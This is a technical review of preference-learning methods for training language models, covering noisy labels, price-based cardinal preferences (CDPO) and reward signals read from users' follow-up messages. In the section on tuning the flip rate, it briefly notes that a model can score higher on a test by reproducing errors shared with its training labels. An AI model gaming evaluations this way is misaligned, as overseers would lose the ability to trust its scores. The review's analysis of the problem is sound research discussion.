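Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested what happens when label flips favour shorter responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and compared DPO, Dr. DPO (an earlier method designed to withstand noisy labels) and their own method, GAPO. GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in a direction that worsens performance on the current batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose reward gaps shrink most. The figures are accuracy on the test set, where guessing would get 50%.

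| Labels flipped | Random flips: DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO | Flips by length: DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-dependent flips, it was still well ahead at 10%, but at 20% and above it did worse than both DPO and guessing. This is likely because random errors look like exceptions to what the model has learned, so a method can safely give exceptions less weight. Errors that all favour short answers form a pattern the model can learn, and the correct labels then look like the exceptions.

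GAPO degraded more gradually, but at 40% length-dependent flips it only tied with DPO. It also detects individual errors poorly. In a test with 20% of labels flipped at random, only 30% of the pairs in its lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, so most of the labels it down-weighted were correct.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates patterned label flips that depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The flips did not change which features DPO learned to reward when the features had a symmetric bell-shaped distribution, but they did when the distribution was skewed. In the skewed case, the paper's correction reduced the error only from 0.591 to 0.566.

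Answer length is a realistic source of label error, because a tired annotator may well favour whichever answer is quicker to read, or assume that the longer one is more thorough. If every annotator has the same habit, it won't cause disagreement, so nothing in the labels will show that it is an error.

### How realistic are artificial flips?

Researchers flip labels deliberately so that they know which ones are wrong. But to start with clean labels, they often remove the close calls first. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs of film reviews whose true rewards differed by more than a threshold. Xu and colleagues dropped UltraFeedback pairs with similar scores, leaving 42,400 of 61,100 for training. Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on the kinds of pairs that were removed. A flipped label is also easier to catch when the pair has an obvious winner. In the simulations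 in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, detection became almost perfect as the flipped pairs became more clear-cut.

Xu and colleagues also generated their flips with a logistic model built on the same kinds of features that their method uses, flipping a label whenever its output passed 0.8. They gave their flip predictor only the length features to make the match less perfect, but it still had to learn a fixed rule of nearly the right form. This may be why their accuracy was higher at 40% flips than at 10%, when it would be expected to fall if the flips were destroying information. Human errors may follow no such rule, or one that depends on things that length doesn't capture, such as whether the annotator knows any chemistry.

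### How could a developer know the flip rate?

Estimates of the flip rate in real data differ widely. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40%, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values between 5% and 20%. The difference matters because, by the 1/(1−2e)² rule, robust DPO needs about 1.2 times as much data as it would with clean labels when the flip rate is 5%, and 25 times as much when it is 40%.

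A developer can't work out e from how often annotators agree without already knowing how much of their disagreement is genuine. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If careful labelers would always agree, and each label is flipped independently, this implies a flip rate of about 16%. If careful labelers would still differ on a fifth of pairs, the flip rate would be only about 7%. If they would differ on 27% of pairs, the observed agreement is consistent with no errors.

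Most researchers treat e as a setting to tune. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values on Anthropic's data and got the best results with 0.1. Wang and colleagues say that the true rate is unobservable and tune it as well. Tuning finds the value that gives the best score on some test. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a model can score higher by reproducing them.

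Another option is to estimate which individual labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) does this during training. With 20% of labels flipped, it gave a flipped pair a higher error estimate than an unflipped one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs with no added flips, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and the method's estimates predicted these disagreements fairly well. But two models can agree and both be wrong about what people want. The same doubt applies to the reference set of 256 summary pairs in another study. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reversed a label in this set wherever three language models all judged it wrong.

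A developer could measure errors more directly by giving annotators a sample of their own comparisons again, with more time and the relevant facts, and counting how many choices they reverse. This would be slow and expensive, and annotators might repeat mistakes they don't recognise. But it would check labels against people's considered choices instead of another model's output. It could also give separate error rates for close calls, long answers and technical subjects, which a single value of e can't represent.

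## The case for measuring how strong a preference is

Even if every binary label were correct, a developer would know only which of two responses was better, not how much the difference mattered. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that this problem is more fundamental than label quality because more binary data cannot solve it. The paper proposes asking annotators to put a price on each improvement.

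The leading example compares two models on three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two prompts, so it wins two out of three. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, model A is far better overall.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer who can rank whole language models, and they assume that this ranking satisfies four standard axioms of decision theory. The developer can compare any two models (completeness), and the comparisons never form a cycle (transitivity). No model is infinitely better than another (continuity). Mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which of the two the developer prefers (independence). It follows that some reward r exists for which the developer always prefers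 the model π with the higher value of

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

A model's value is the average reward of its responses to each prompt, summed over all prompts. A prompt is important if the rewards of good and bad responses to it are far apart.

Two rewards r₁ and r₂ rank models the same way exactly when r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x) for some positive a. The shift b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, like the shift that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine, but the scale a must be the same for every prompt. To choose between models, the developer therefore has to know how the reward gap between two responses to one prompt compares with the gap on another prompt.

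Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't show how strong a preference is. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first model answers a medical question better, and the second writes a better poem. Two developers agree about every pair of responses, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers the second. Their ordinal data are identical, so an algorithm given only these data has to return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind won't help, and neither will switching from RLHF to DPO.

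The theorem rules out an algorithm that is right for every possible preference, but not one that is right for most developers. A developer could give medical prompts more weight, or have a language model rate how much each difference matters. The theorem also covers only comparisons within a prompt. If annotators said which of two improvements mattered more, their answers would distinguish the two developers and would still be ordinal. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength is enough to determine a utility function up to its zero point and unit. So annotators may not need to state amounts.

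The problem arises only if training has to trade one prompt off against another, since everyone would accept a model that gave the best response to every prompt. The KL penalty alone creates such trade-offs. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give the better or the worse response to each of two prompts, and the penalty weight is 1. If the reward gap is 2 on both prompts, the optimal policy gives the better response 88% of the time on each. If the true gaps are 4 and 0.2, the policy should give the better response 98% of the time on the first prompt and 55% on the second.

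Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a real DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 validation pairs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. They conclude that DPO makes trade-offs without any data on how to make them. Some of the pairs whose loss rose may have been mislabeled, though, and a better model should have a higher loss on a mislabeled pair.

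### Willingness to pay and CDPO

Willingness to pay is the most a person would spend to get one thing instead of another. Economists have long used it to measure how much people value goods. In Whitfill and Slocum's version, labelers put the better response on top and enter the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one.

Dollar amounts have an advantage over a rating scale because their steps are equal, so $5 is worth five times as much as $1. This requires an extra dollar to be worth the same to the labeler however much they have already spent, which Whitfill and Slocum assume.

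Write w_i for the price of moving from response y_i to the better response y_i′. The reward model then minimises the squared error

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

and the language model maximises average reward as usual. With accurate prices for every prompt and every pair of responses, Whitfill and Slocum prove, this procedure always finds the developer's favourite among the feasible models. They also derive a version without a separate reward model, called Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization, or CDPO, which minimises

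$$\sum_i \left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i'\mid x_i)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)} - w_i\right)^2$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and DPO pushes equally hard on the reward gap of every pair. CDPO pushes in proportion to the price. One labeled pair in the paper has a price of 6.34 and another has 0.13, so CDPO initially pushes about 49 times as hard on the first. CDPO stops widening the gap once it equals the price and narrows it if it overshoots, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

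Whitfill and Slocum changed the data but used an existing type of loss. An earlier method, REBEL, fits the same kind of regression but takes the gaps from a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons. IPO, the squared-loss variant of DPO, amounts to CDPO with the same price on every pair. Developers who already have labels such as "slightly better" can use them through margin, scaled or ordinal losses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) develops the ordinal losses.

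### The CardinalPrefs dataset

The public CardinalPrefs dataset records how much labelers valued the improvement from one response to another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They gave some values as prices and others relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The conversations come from Anthropic's dialogue data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The five labelers, undergraduates and experienced freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. They said that naming a price made each item take roughly 6–10% longer, so collecting preference strength would add little labeling time.

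Each training pair has a price from only one labeler. On a small separate set, labelers agreed about 67% of the time, somewhat less often than in InstructGPT. They also earned bonuses for agreeing, which could have discouraged them from recording real differences in taste.

In the pair with a price of 6.34, the prompt asks for common data structures, and the labeler preferred a full answer to a response that consisted only of "#NAME?". A spreadsheet displays that message when it can't read a formula, so a mishandled file may well have produced the response. The high price is sensible, but the case is too easy to reveal much about how labelers price ordinary differences. In the pair with a price of 0.13, both responses explain the term "nuclear family" acceptably, but one is more formal and informative.

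To check whether the prices contain information that binary labels lack, Whitfill and Slocum had CDPO and DPO predict the prices of held-out pairs. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.9% lower than DPO's. But only CDPO had been trained on prices, and its training loss was squared error.

A model can reduce squared error just by making smaller predictions. Suppose the two responses come in random order, so that prices average zero, and DPO's predictions have the same spread as the prices but are unrelated to them. DPO's mean squared error is then twice the variance of the prices. A model that predicts zero for every pair has half that error, though its predictions carry no information about preference strength. DPO's predictions are presumably somewhat related to the prices, so the real comparison is more informative than this example. Still, a fairer test would first have rescaled DPO's predictions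 to fit the prices as closely as possible.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum asked people to compare whole models. This is normally impractical, so they used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers chose the better response to each prompt, gave a price, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each had to find the best mixture of the two models, and a method counted as correct if it put more weight on a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other.

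Because there is so little to learn, DPO in effect picks the model that wins two of the three prompts, while CDPO adds up the prices. CDPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 points with a standard error of 1.4. The whole difference comes from the 48 cases where the methods disagreed. CDPO was correct in 44 of these and DPO in 16. Both were correct in some of them because labelers could be indifferent between the models.

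This is the most direct evidence for the theory, since real people judged the result. It also shows that counting wins usually works when there are only three prompts. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because labelers who had just named three prices may have added them up when they chose a model, which would favour CDPO. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results. If the 401 cases include the pilot, they are not an independent test of the pilot's results.

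In the second experiment, they simulated preferences with a reward model that they had fine-tuned on CardinalPrefs and treated as the truth. It scored both responses in each pair from UltraFeedback. They gave CDPO the exact difference between the two scores and DPO only the sign of that difference. They then used each method to train Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

CDPO's average reward gain over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with small reward differences, and CDPO's advantage was greatest on pairs with large differences. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that CDPO would outperform DPO even with a tenth of the data, but these step counts support a figure closer to a seventh.

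No labeler can supply such exact differences, so the simulation only gives an idea of how much error-free strength labels could help. Labels from people would presumably help less. Christiano and colleagues found in their robot simulations that even exact amounts don't always help.

The third experiment used the same training procedure with the human labels in CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table give the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model assigned the higher implicit reward to the preferred response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the importance weights and sorted improvements into substance and style. The last row comes from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4.

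| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO gets no more pairs right overall, but it does better on the pairs that matter and worse on style. The importance weights are better evidence than the price weights, because CDPO was trained on prices but not on Claude's ratings. On tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

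However, the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report no standard errors for them. Both methods did little better than guessing on the full set. The two style figures match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so that row may depend on very few pairs. CDPO's lead on Arena-Hard is roughly ten wins over 500 prompts, and both models lost to GPT-4 about 19 times out of 20.

The results also depended heavily on the penalty weight β, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly, well below guessing. CDPO was never less accurate than DPO in these runs, but changing β affected its accuracy more than changing the method did.

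These experiments compare CDPO only with DPO, so they don't separate the effect of the prices from the effect of the squared loss. The squared loss may help on its own, since IPO, which also uses one, beat DPO in Wang and colleagues' tests with binary labels. Training CDPO with the same price on every pair, or with the prices shuffled between pairs, would show how much the real prices add.

### Do choice frequencies already measure strength?

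The theorem assumes that the better response wins every comparison. But real annotators don't always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison, and under the Bradley-Terry model, how often their choice changes indicates how strong their preference is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* points out that many repeated comparisons by one person would recover that person's utilities up to a constant, which is enough for a developer to pick the best response. Choice frequencies can reflect strength of preference even without Bradley-Terry's logistic curve. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) cites conditions, published by Debreu in 1958, under which the chance of choosing one option over another rises with the difference in utility.

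Whitfill and Slocum reply that how often people choose one response over another doesn't show how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice if they can tell which is which. Bradley-Terry assigns both pairs about the same gap because it measures gaps relative to the randomness in people's choices. If a spelling correction is worth 0.2 with noise of 0.05, and a medical correction is worth 100 with noise of 25, both give log odds of 4, so people make the right choice 98% of the time.

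This seems right, and it means Bradley-Terry gaps are comparable across prompts only if people's choices are about equally noisy on all of them. Prices also don't reflect flaws that labelers miss, since a labeler who doesn't notice a subtle medical error won't offer anything to remove it.

Whitfill and Slocum add that most pairs get only one label, so a reward model has to infer frequencies from similar pairs.

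Their third argument is weaker. They say that Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution of prices, whereas the prices in CardinalPrefs are more tightly clustered and have thinner tails. But Bradley-Terry describes the random error when people judge the same pair, and does not restrict how the true gaps vary across thousands of different pairs. The shape of the distribution would be evidence against Bradley-Terry only if prices contained the same random error as choices.

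Kaufmann and colleagues compared two measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair. With agreement among annotators as the measure, their reward model scored 3.0 points higher than a Bradley-Terry model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. With annotators' own reports of a slight or clear preference, the gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. They suggest that this gain was small because self-reports are noisy and too few comparisons had different strength labels. These results favour measuring strength by how often annotators agree, but RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model identifies the best response to a prompt. It doesn't test trade-offs between prompts, which are the reason for collecting prices.

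### Are hypothetical prices accurate?

The labelers for CardinalPrefs never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, in which Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 83 comparisons of hypothetical and real payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, which is fairly reassuring, but the mean was 2.60 and the highest was 25. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

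Exaggerating every price by the same factor would do no harm, because the ranking of models would stay the same. However, Murphy and colleagues found that the exaggeration grows with the amount. Hypothetical and real payments were about equal at a stated $10, but hypothetical payments were 1.5 times the real ones at $21.50 and twice the real ones at $32.50. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) also found a larger bias for more valuable products.

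This exaggeration could reverse a trade-off. Suppose a labeler prices one improvement at $32.50 and two others at $10 each, so the single improvement wins by $32.50 to $20. If the labeler exaggerates at the rates above, the single improvement is really worth $16.25 and the other two are worth more, at $20 together. These rates come from studies of many different goods and may not apply to one labeler's prices for chatbot responses. No plausible correction would change the result in a case as lopsided as the medical error, but many real trade-offs will be closer.

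The two meta-analyses support different ways of asking. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options than when they named an amount, the method used for CardinalPrefs. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that direct questions are more accurate than indirect methods, which infer the amount from choices.

Labelers may not have a definite price in mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct preferences on the spot, and that they sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number. For CardinalPrefs, labelers rank the two responses before pricing the difference, so this reversal can't appear within a pair, but it could still distort the relative prices of different pairs.

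Ghafouri and colleagues also examined ratings in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum's quality checks did not include asking the same labeler to price the same pair twice.

### Comparing one person's prices with another's

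Whitfill and Slocum say in a footnote that they are not trying to combine the preferences of different people, because the preferences in the theorem belong to a single developer. But the prices come from five labelers, and training on all the prices together combines the labelers' preferences.

To put the labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by that person's standard deviation. This is harmless with one labeler, but with several it assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. In the earlier example, 60% of people value A over B by one unit and 40% value B over A by five, so the average price correctly favours B by 1.4. If the minority's prices are five times as large as the majority's on every pair, dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the minority's 5 to the majority's 1, and A wins by 0.2, just as it does with binary labels.

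Without this adjustment, people with more money would have more influence because they can afford to name higher prices. The developer can't tell from the prices alone whether a labeler has a strong preference or is wealthy.

Even if the amounts were comparable, developers would still have to decide how to combine them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe one response that is worth 2 to everyone and another that is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both are worth 2 on average. A developer who wants broad approval could instead multiply the values, which favours the first response (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). Whitfill and Slocum's squared-error loss fits the average price, so it gives both responses the same reward.

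Binary labels are especially poor for decisions of this kind, because pooled votes look the same whether people are indifferent or evenly split. *Distortion of AI Alignment* quantifies the possible loss. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose the option they value more 99.3% of the time when the two options differ by the full 1. If each person makes one comparison, every training method will, for some populations, achieve at most about 40% of the best possible average utility.

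Besides prices, Halpern and colleagues describe ordinal ways to get more information. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of preference exist in the population and how common each is. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can serve the same purpose, and the time they take to choose may also partly indicate how strong their preference is. To use two comparisons from the same person, the developer has to record who made them, which pooled training data often omit.

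## The case for reading reward scores from users' own words

Chatbot users often judge responses without being asked. They write "perfect, thanks", point out a mistake, or repeat the request in plainer words. Developers who train on these messages don't need labelers to choose between responses or name prices for them. The messages come from the people who use the product, and they keep arriving as tastes change. Their wording also gives some sense of how good or bad the user found the response, since "completely useless" is worse than "not quite". Each message is tied to an account, so a developer could keep each user's feedback separate.

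But users don't write these messages as ratings, so a developer has to infer whether a message is about the previous response and, if so, how satisfied the user was. Training on these inferred scores helps only to the extent that users' satisfaction reflects how well the model served them.

### How ARF-RLHF scores a reply

Zhang (2026), in *ARF-RLHF*, takes the idea most literally. Adaptive Reward-Following (ARF) measures the mood of the user's next message and uses it to grade the previous response. Zhang argues that binary labels are expensive, lag behind changes in taste and capture only what a group tends to like.

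ARF uses two small text classifiers. The first, the static scorer, estimates the probability that a user's follow-up message expresses a negative, neutral or positive reaction. It computes three numbers for each word or piece of a word, averages them over the message, and converts the averages into these probabilities.

To train it, Zhang assembled a dataset called Emotion3, with 78,630 texts from four existing collections of everyday dialogues, online comments, written accounts of emotional experiences, and tweets. Zhang placed each collection's emotion labels on a scale from 0 to 3, then labeled texts at 1 or below negative, those at 1.5 neutral, and those at 2 or above positive. Two language models supplied the scores for 15,000 of the tweets.

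On this scale, grief scores 0, the worst value, and surprise counts as positive. The scale is a fair way to sort emotions but a doubtful way to grade a chatbot. A user who writes that their father has died and asks for help with the eulogy is expressing grief without complaining about the previous answer, whereas a user who calmly points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra is complaining about it.

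The second classifier, the adaptive scorer, takes a prompt and a response and predicts how a user would react. It is the reward model in this system. ARF needs it because the language model writes new responses during training, and no user has replied to those. The adaptive scorer starts as a copy of the static one and learns from its outputs, which serve as soft labels. If the static scorer gives a reply the probabilities 0.08 negative, 0.90 neutral and 0.02 positive, the loss is

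$$-\big(0.08\,\ln q_{-} + 0.90\,\ln q_{0} + 0.02\,\ln q_{+}\big)$$

where the q's are the adaptive scorer's own probabilities. The loss is lowest when they match the soft label.

To get a single reward, ARF subtracts the negative probability from the positive one:

$$S = p_{+} - p_{-} = 0.02 - 0.08 = -0.06$$

Zhang counts this as an advantage over binary labels, because an ambiguous reply leads to a tiny update instead of a forced win or loss. But the subtraction can give an indifferent user the same score as one whose reaction the scorer can't classify as positive or negative. Probabilities of 0.48, 0.10 and 0.42 also give −0.06, though the first user was almost certainly indifferent and the second almost certainly was not.

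Scores read from users' words are affected by how strict each user is, whereas comparisons cancel out that difference. If a developer pools many users' replies, responses to effusive users will look better than equally good responses to terse users.

### Balancing old evidence against new

A single user writes few messages, and a scorer trained only on the latest ones soon loses what it learned before. Zhang's first safeguard is experience replay, which takes some training examples from the original satisfaction data instead of new feedback. The table shows the scorer's accuracy on Emotion3 and on new feedback based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

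| Share of replayed examples | New feedback (GSM8K) | Original data (Emotion3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before adapting | 53.5% | 73.8% |
| None | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| Half | 56.4% | 70.9% |

Replaying half the time costs about 4 points on the new feedback and saves almost 12 on the old data.

The second safeguard is a formula for mixing scores. Zhang enlarges the dataset by swapping in synonyms and cutting conversations short. No user has commented on the altered versions, so ARF gives them a blend of the two scorers' outputs. The adaptive scorer's weight in the blend is

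$$w = \sigma\big(k\,(c - 0.5)\big)$$

where c is the cosine similarity of the two sets of probabilities, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap, and k sets how sharply the weight responds. With c = 0.7 and k = 6, the weight is σ(1.2), or about 0.77, so the blend is 77% adaptive and 23% static.

ARF uses the same formula to update old feedback, blending each stored score with the adaptive scorer's latest one. Oddly, the new score gets the most weight when it agrees with the old one, which is when the weight hardly matters. Suppose a user once loved jokes and now hates them, so that the stored score is fully positive and the new one fully negative. Then c is 0 and the new score gets a weight of only 4.7%. If the scorer keeps giving the same score, the stored score takes five rounds of re-scoring to become mostly negative. This protects well against one bad mood but responds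 slowly when a user's preferences really change.

Updating the scores slowly still worked better than not updating them in Zhang's test. The test reversed the preferences in two datasets and checked whether scores fell for the material that had been preferred. With re-scoring, those scores fell by 9.4% on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and by 0.5% on GSM8K. Without it, they rose by 7.8% and 3.7%, respectively. On GSM8K, re-scoring did little more than stop the scores from rising.

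### TraceBias, and a sign that looks wrong

TraceBias is the algorithm that trains the language model on these scores. It adds up the scores of the model's responses over the turns of a conversation, multiplying by a discount γ = 0.99 for each further turn, and does the same for a set of reference responses:

$$S_{\text{model}} = \sum_{j} \gamma^{\,j-1} S^{(j)}_{\text{model}}, \qquad S_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{j} \gamma^{\,j-1} S^{(j)}_{\text{ref}}$$

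In slightly simplified notation, the printed loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big(S_{\text{ref}}^{(i)} - S_{\text{model}}^{(i)}\big)\,\rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ln\frac{P_\theta(y_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\right)$$

Here ρ_i measures how much more likely the model has become to write response i, averaged over its T_i tokens (words or pieces of words). The averaging keeps long responses from dominating. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 2.7 times as likely, but ρ rises only to 1.01. Zhang credits the averaging and the normalised scores for most of the method's advantage.

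The sign in the TraceBias loss appears to be reversed so that, taken literally, it rewards responses that score below the reference. If the model's response scores 0.5 and the reference scores 0.2, the bracket is −0.3 and the loss is +0.3ρ, so minimising the loss makes the better response less likely. With the scores swapped, the loss is −0.3ρ, and training makes the worse response more likely.

Zhang's pseudocode has the same sign and then takes a gradient descent step, so the formula isn't simply meant to be maximised. Swapping the two scores would fix it. So would letting ρ refer to the reference response, since the model should learn to imitate the reference whenever it scores higher than the model's own attempt. The reported improvements suggest that the code differs from what the paper prints, but anyone who implements TraceBias from the formula should check the sign.

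### What the ARF experiments measured

The static scorer classified 70–76% of texts correctly on standard emotion datasets. The neutral class is especially hard to identify. Zhang gave three large language models a sample of Emotion3 in which a third of the texts were neutral, and their estimates of the neutral share ranged from 24% to 37%.

Zhang then trained four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Across the tasks, TraceBias beat PPO by 3.3% on average and DPO by 7.6%. These figures come from an experiment without users. Zhang started with question-and-answer datasets, made variants through four rounds of synonym replacement, and added stock praise or blame (such as "Your answer is absolutely wrong!") to strengthen the signal. The static scorer labelled the results, and the adaptive scorer learned from those labels. In each DPO pair, the response with the higher adaptive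 score counted as the winner. The same scorer graded the trained models on held-out prompts.

The gains therefore show how well each method raises one scorer's ratings. TraceBias also had an advantage because it trained on the ratings, while DPO was given only which of two near-paraphrases scored higher. Whitfill and Slocum's simulation had the same imbalance. Zhang justifies the design by arguing that AI judges give unstable verdicts, whereas a fixed scorer gives every method the same preferences to optimise for. That is a reasonable way to compare optimisers, but it can't show whether anyone would be happier with the result.

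Two further tests used outside judges. In one, the language model DeepSeek-V3 supplied 1,000 preference labels for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, and also judged the outcome. TraceBias won 52% of its comparisons with the untrained model and lost 44%. DPO won 49% and lost 47%, and PPO lost more often than it won.

The other test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, the only dataset in which people had chosen between the responses. GPT-5 rated the output of DPO, the ordinary binary method, better than the untrained model's 57% of the time, against 54% for TraceBias and 51% for KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. DPO's lead is small enough that it could be due to chance.

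Zhang (2026) lists the lack of human evaluation and the use of small models as limitations, and answers "no" to the question about human annotators or research subjects in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper. The lack of human evaluation is the more serious limitation, because the method is meant to follow individual users. A dataset stood in for each user, and ARF followed changes that Zhang had made to the data, but it is not yet known whether it would follow a person.

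### How much feedback real conversations contain

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. The team had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages by the opinion they expressed of the previous response. About 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Of the neutral messages the team read, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous response. Most of the messages a system like ARF processed would be like these.

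The shares depend on what counts as feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also sorted WildChat messages, but they counted any retry that added something to the request. These retries made up about 36% of follow-ups, and 83% of all messages after the fifth turn. Praise was again rare, at just over 1% of all messages.

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on this material. They graded follow-ups on five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, used the neutral middle level whenever the evidence was weak, and then discarded most of it. To get more positive examples, they kept about 12,000 neutral messages that came within two turns of praise on a similar subject. This left 186,000 responses with grades from 1 to 4. For each response, the reward model estimates the probability that the grade y is above 1, above 2 and above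 3, and the reward is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. Training uses only the order of the grades, but the final sum treats the steps between them as equal.

The version with 8 billion parameters scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, however, it scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best conventional model. Peng and colleagues suggest that users object to long, wrong answers in real use, which would explain why style misled the model less often on RM-Bench. The model was no better than the conventional ones at predicting ordinary human preferences.

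Grades also put responses to different prompts on a common scale, which comparisons within a prompt can't do. In a test on 948 held-out responses from many conversations, Peng and colleagues' model separated well-received responses from badly received ones much better than conventional reward models did. The test favours their model somewhat, since the test labels came from the same automatic sorting as the model's training data.

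Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and even a few of these misleading complaints can badly distort a reward model. The team found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without the correction, the smaller version of the model preferred the refusal in only 28.5% of the cases that called for one, compared with 90.4% with it. But the correction mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another, which the paper doesn't discuss at length. On harmless prompts, where the model should prefer the helpful answer, it did so 97.0% of the time without the correction and 72.0% with it.

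Sorting the messages also introduces errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 108 conversations by hand and had the language model GPT-4o-mini do the same. The model chose correctly among positive, negative and no feedback 55% of the time, and it found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback. Human annotators agreed with each other far better. Peng and colleagues used a stronger model, read a sample of its labels and found few errors among the clearly positive and negative ones. This problem may therefore shrink as models improve.

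### Using what the user actually asked for

A single score loses most of the information in a complaint. If a chatbot answers in a full sentence and the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the reply shows exactly what was wrong, while a mood score records only mild annoyance.

Jin and colleagues had the language model rewrite each unsatisfactory response using the user's comment, then ran DPO with the rewrite as the winner and the original as the loser. They also gave the model a written summary of each user's preferences, which makes this partly a per-user method. The model's win rate against ChatGPT's original responses, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. A small human study also found an improvement.

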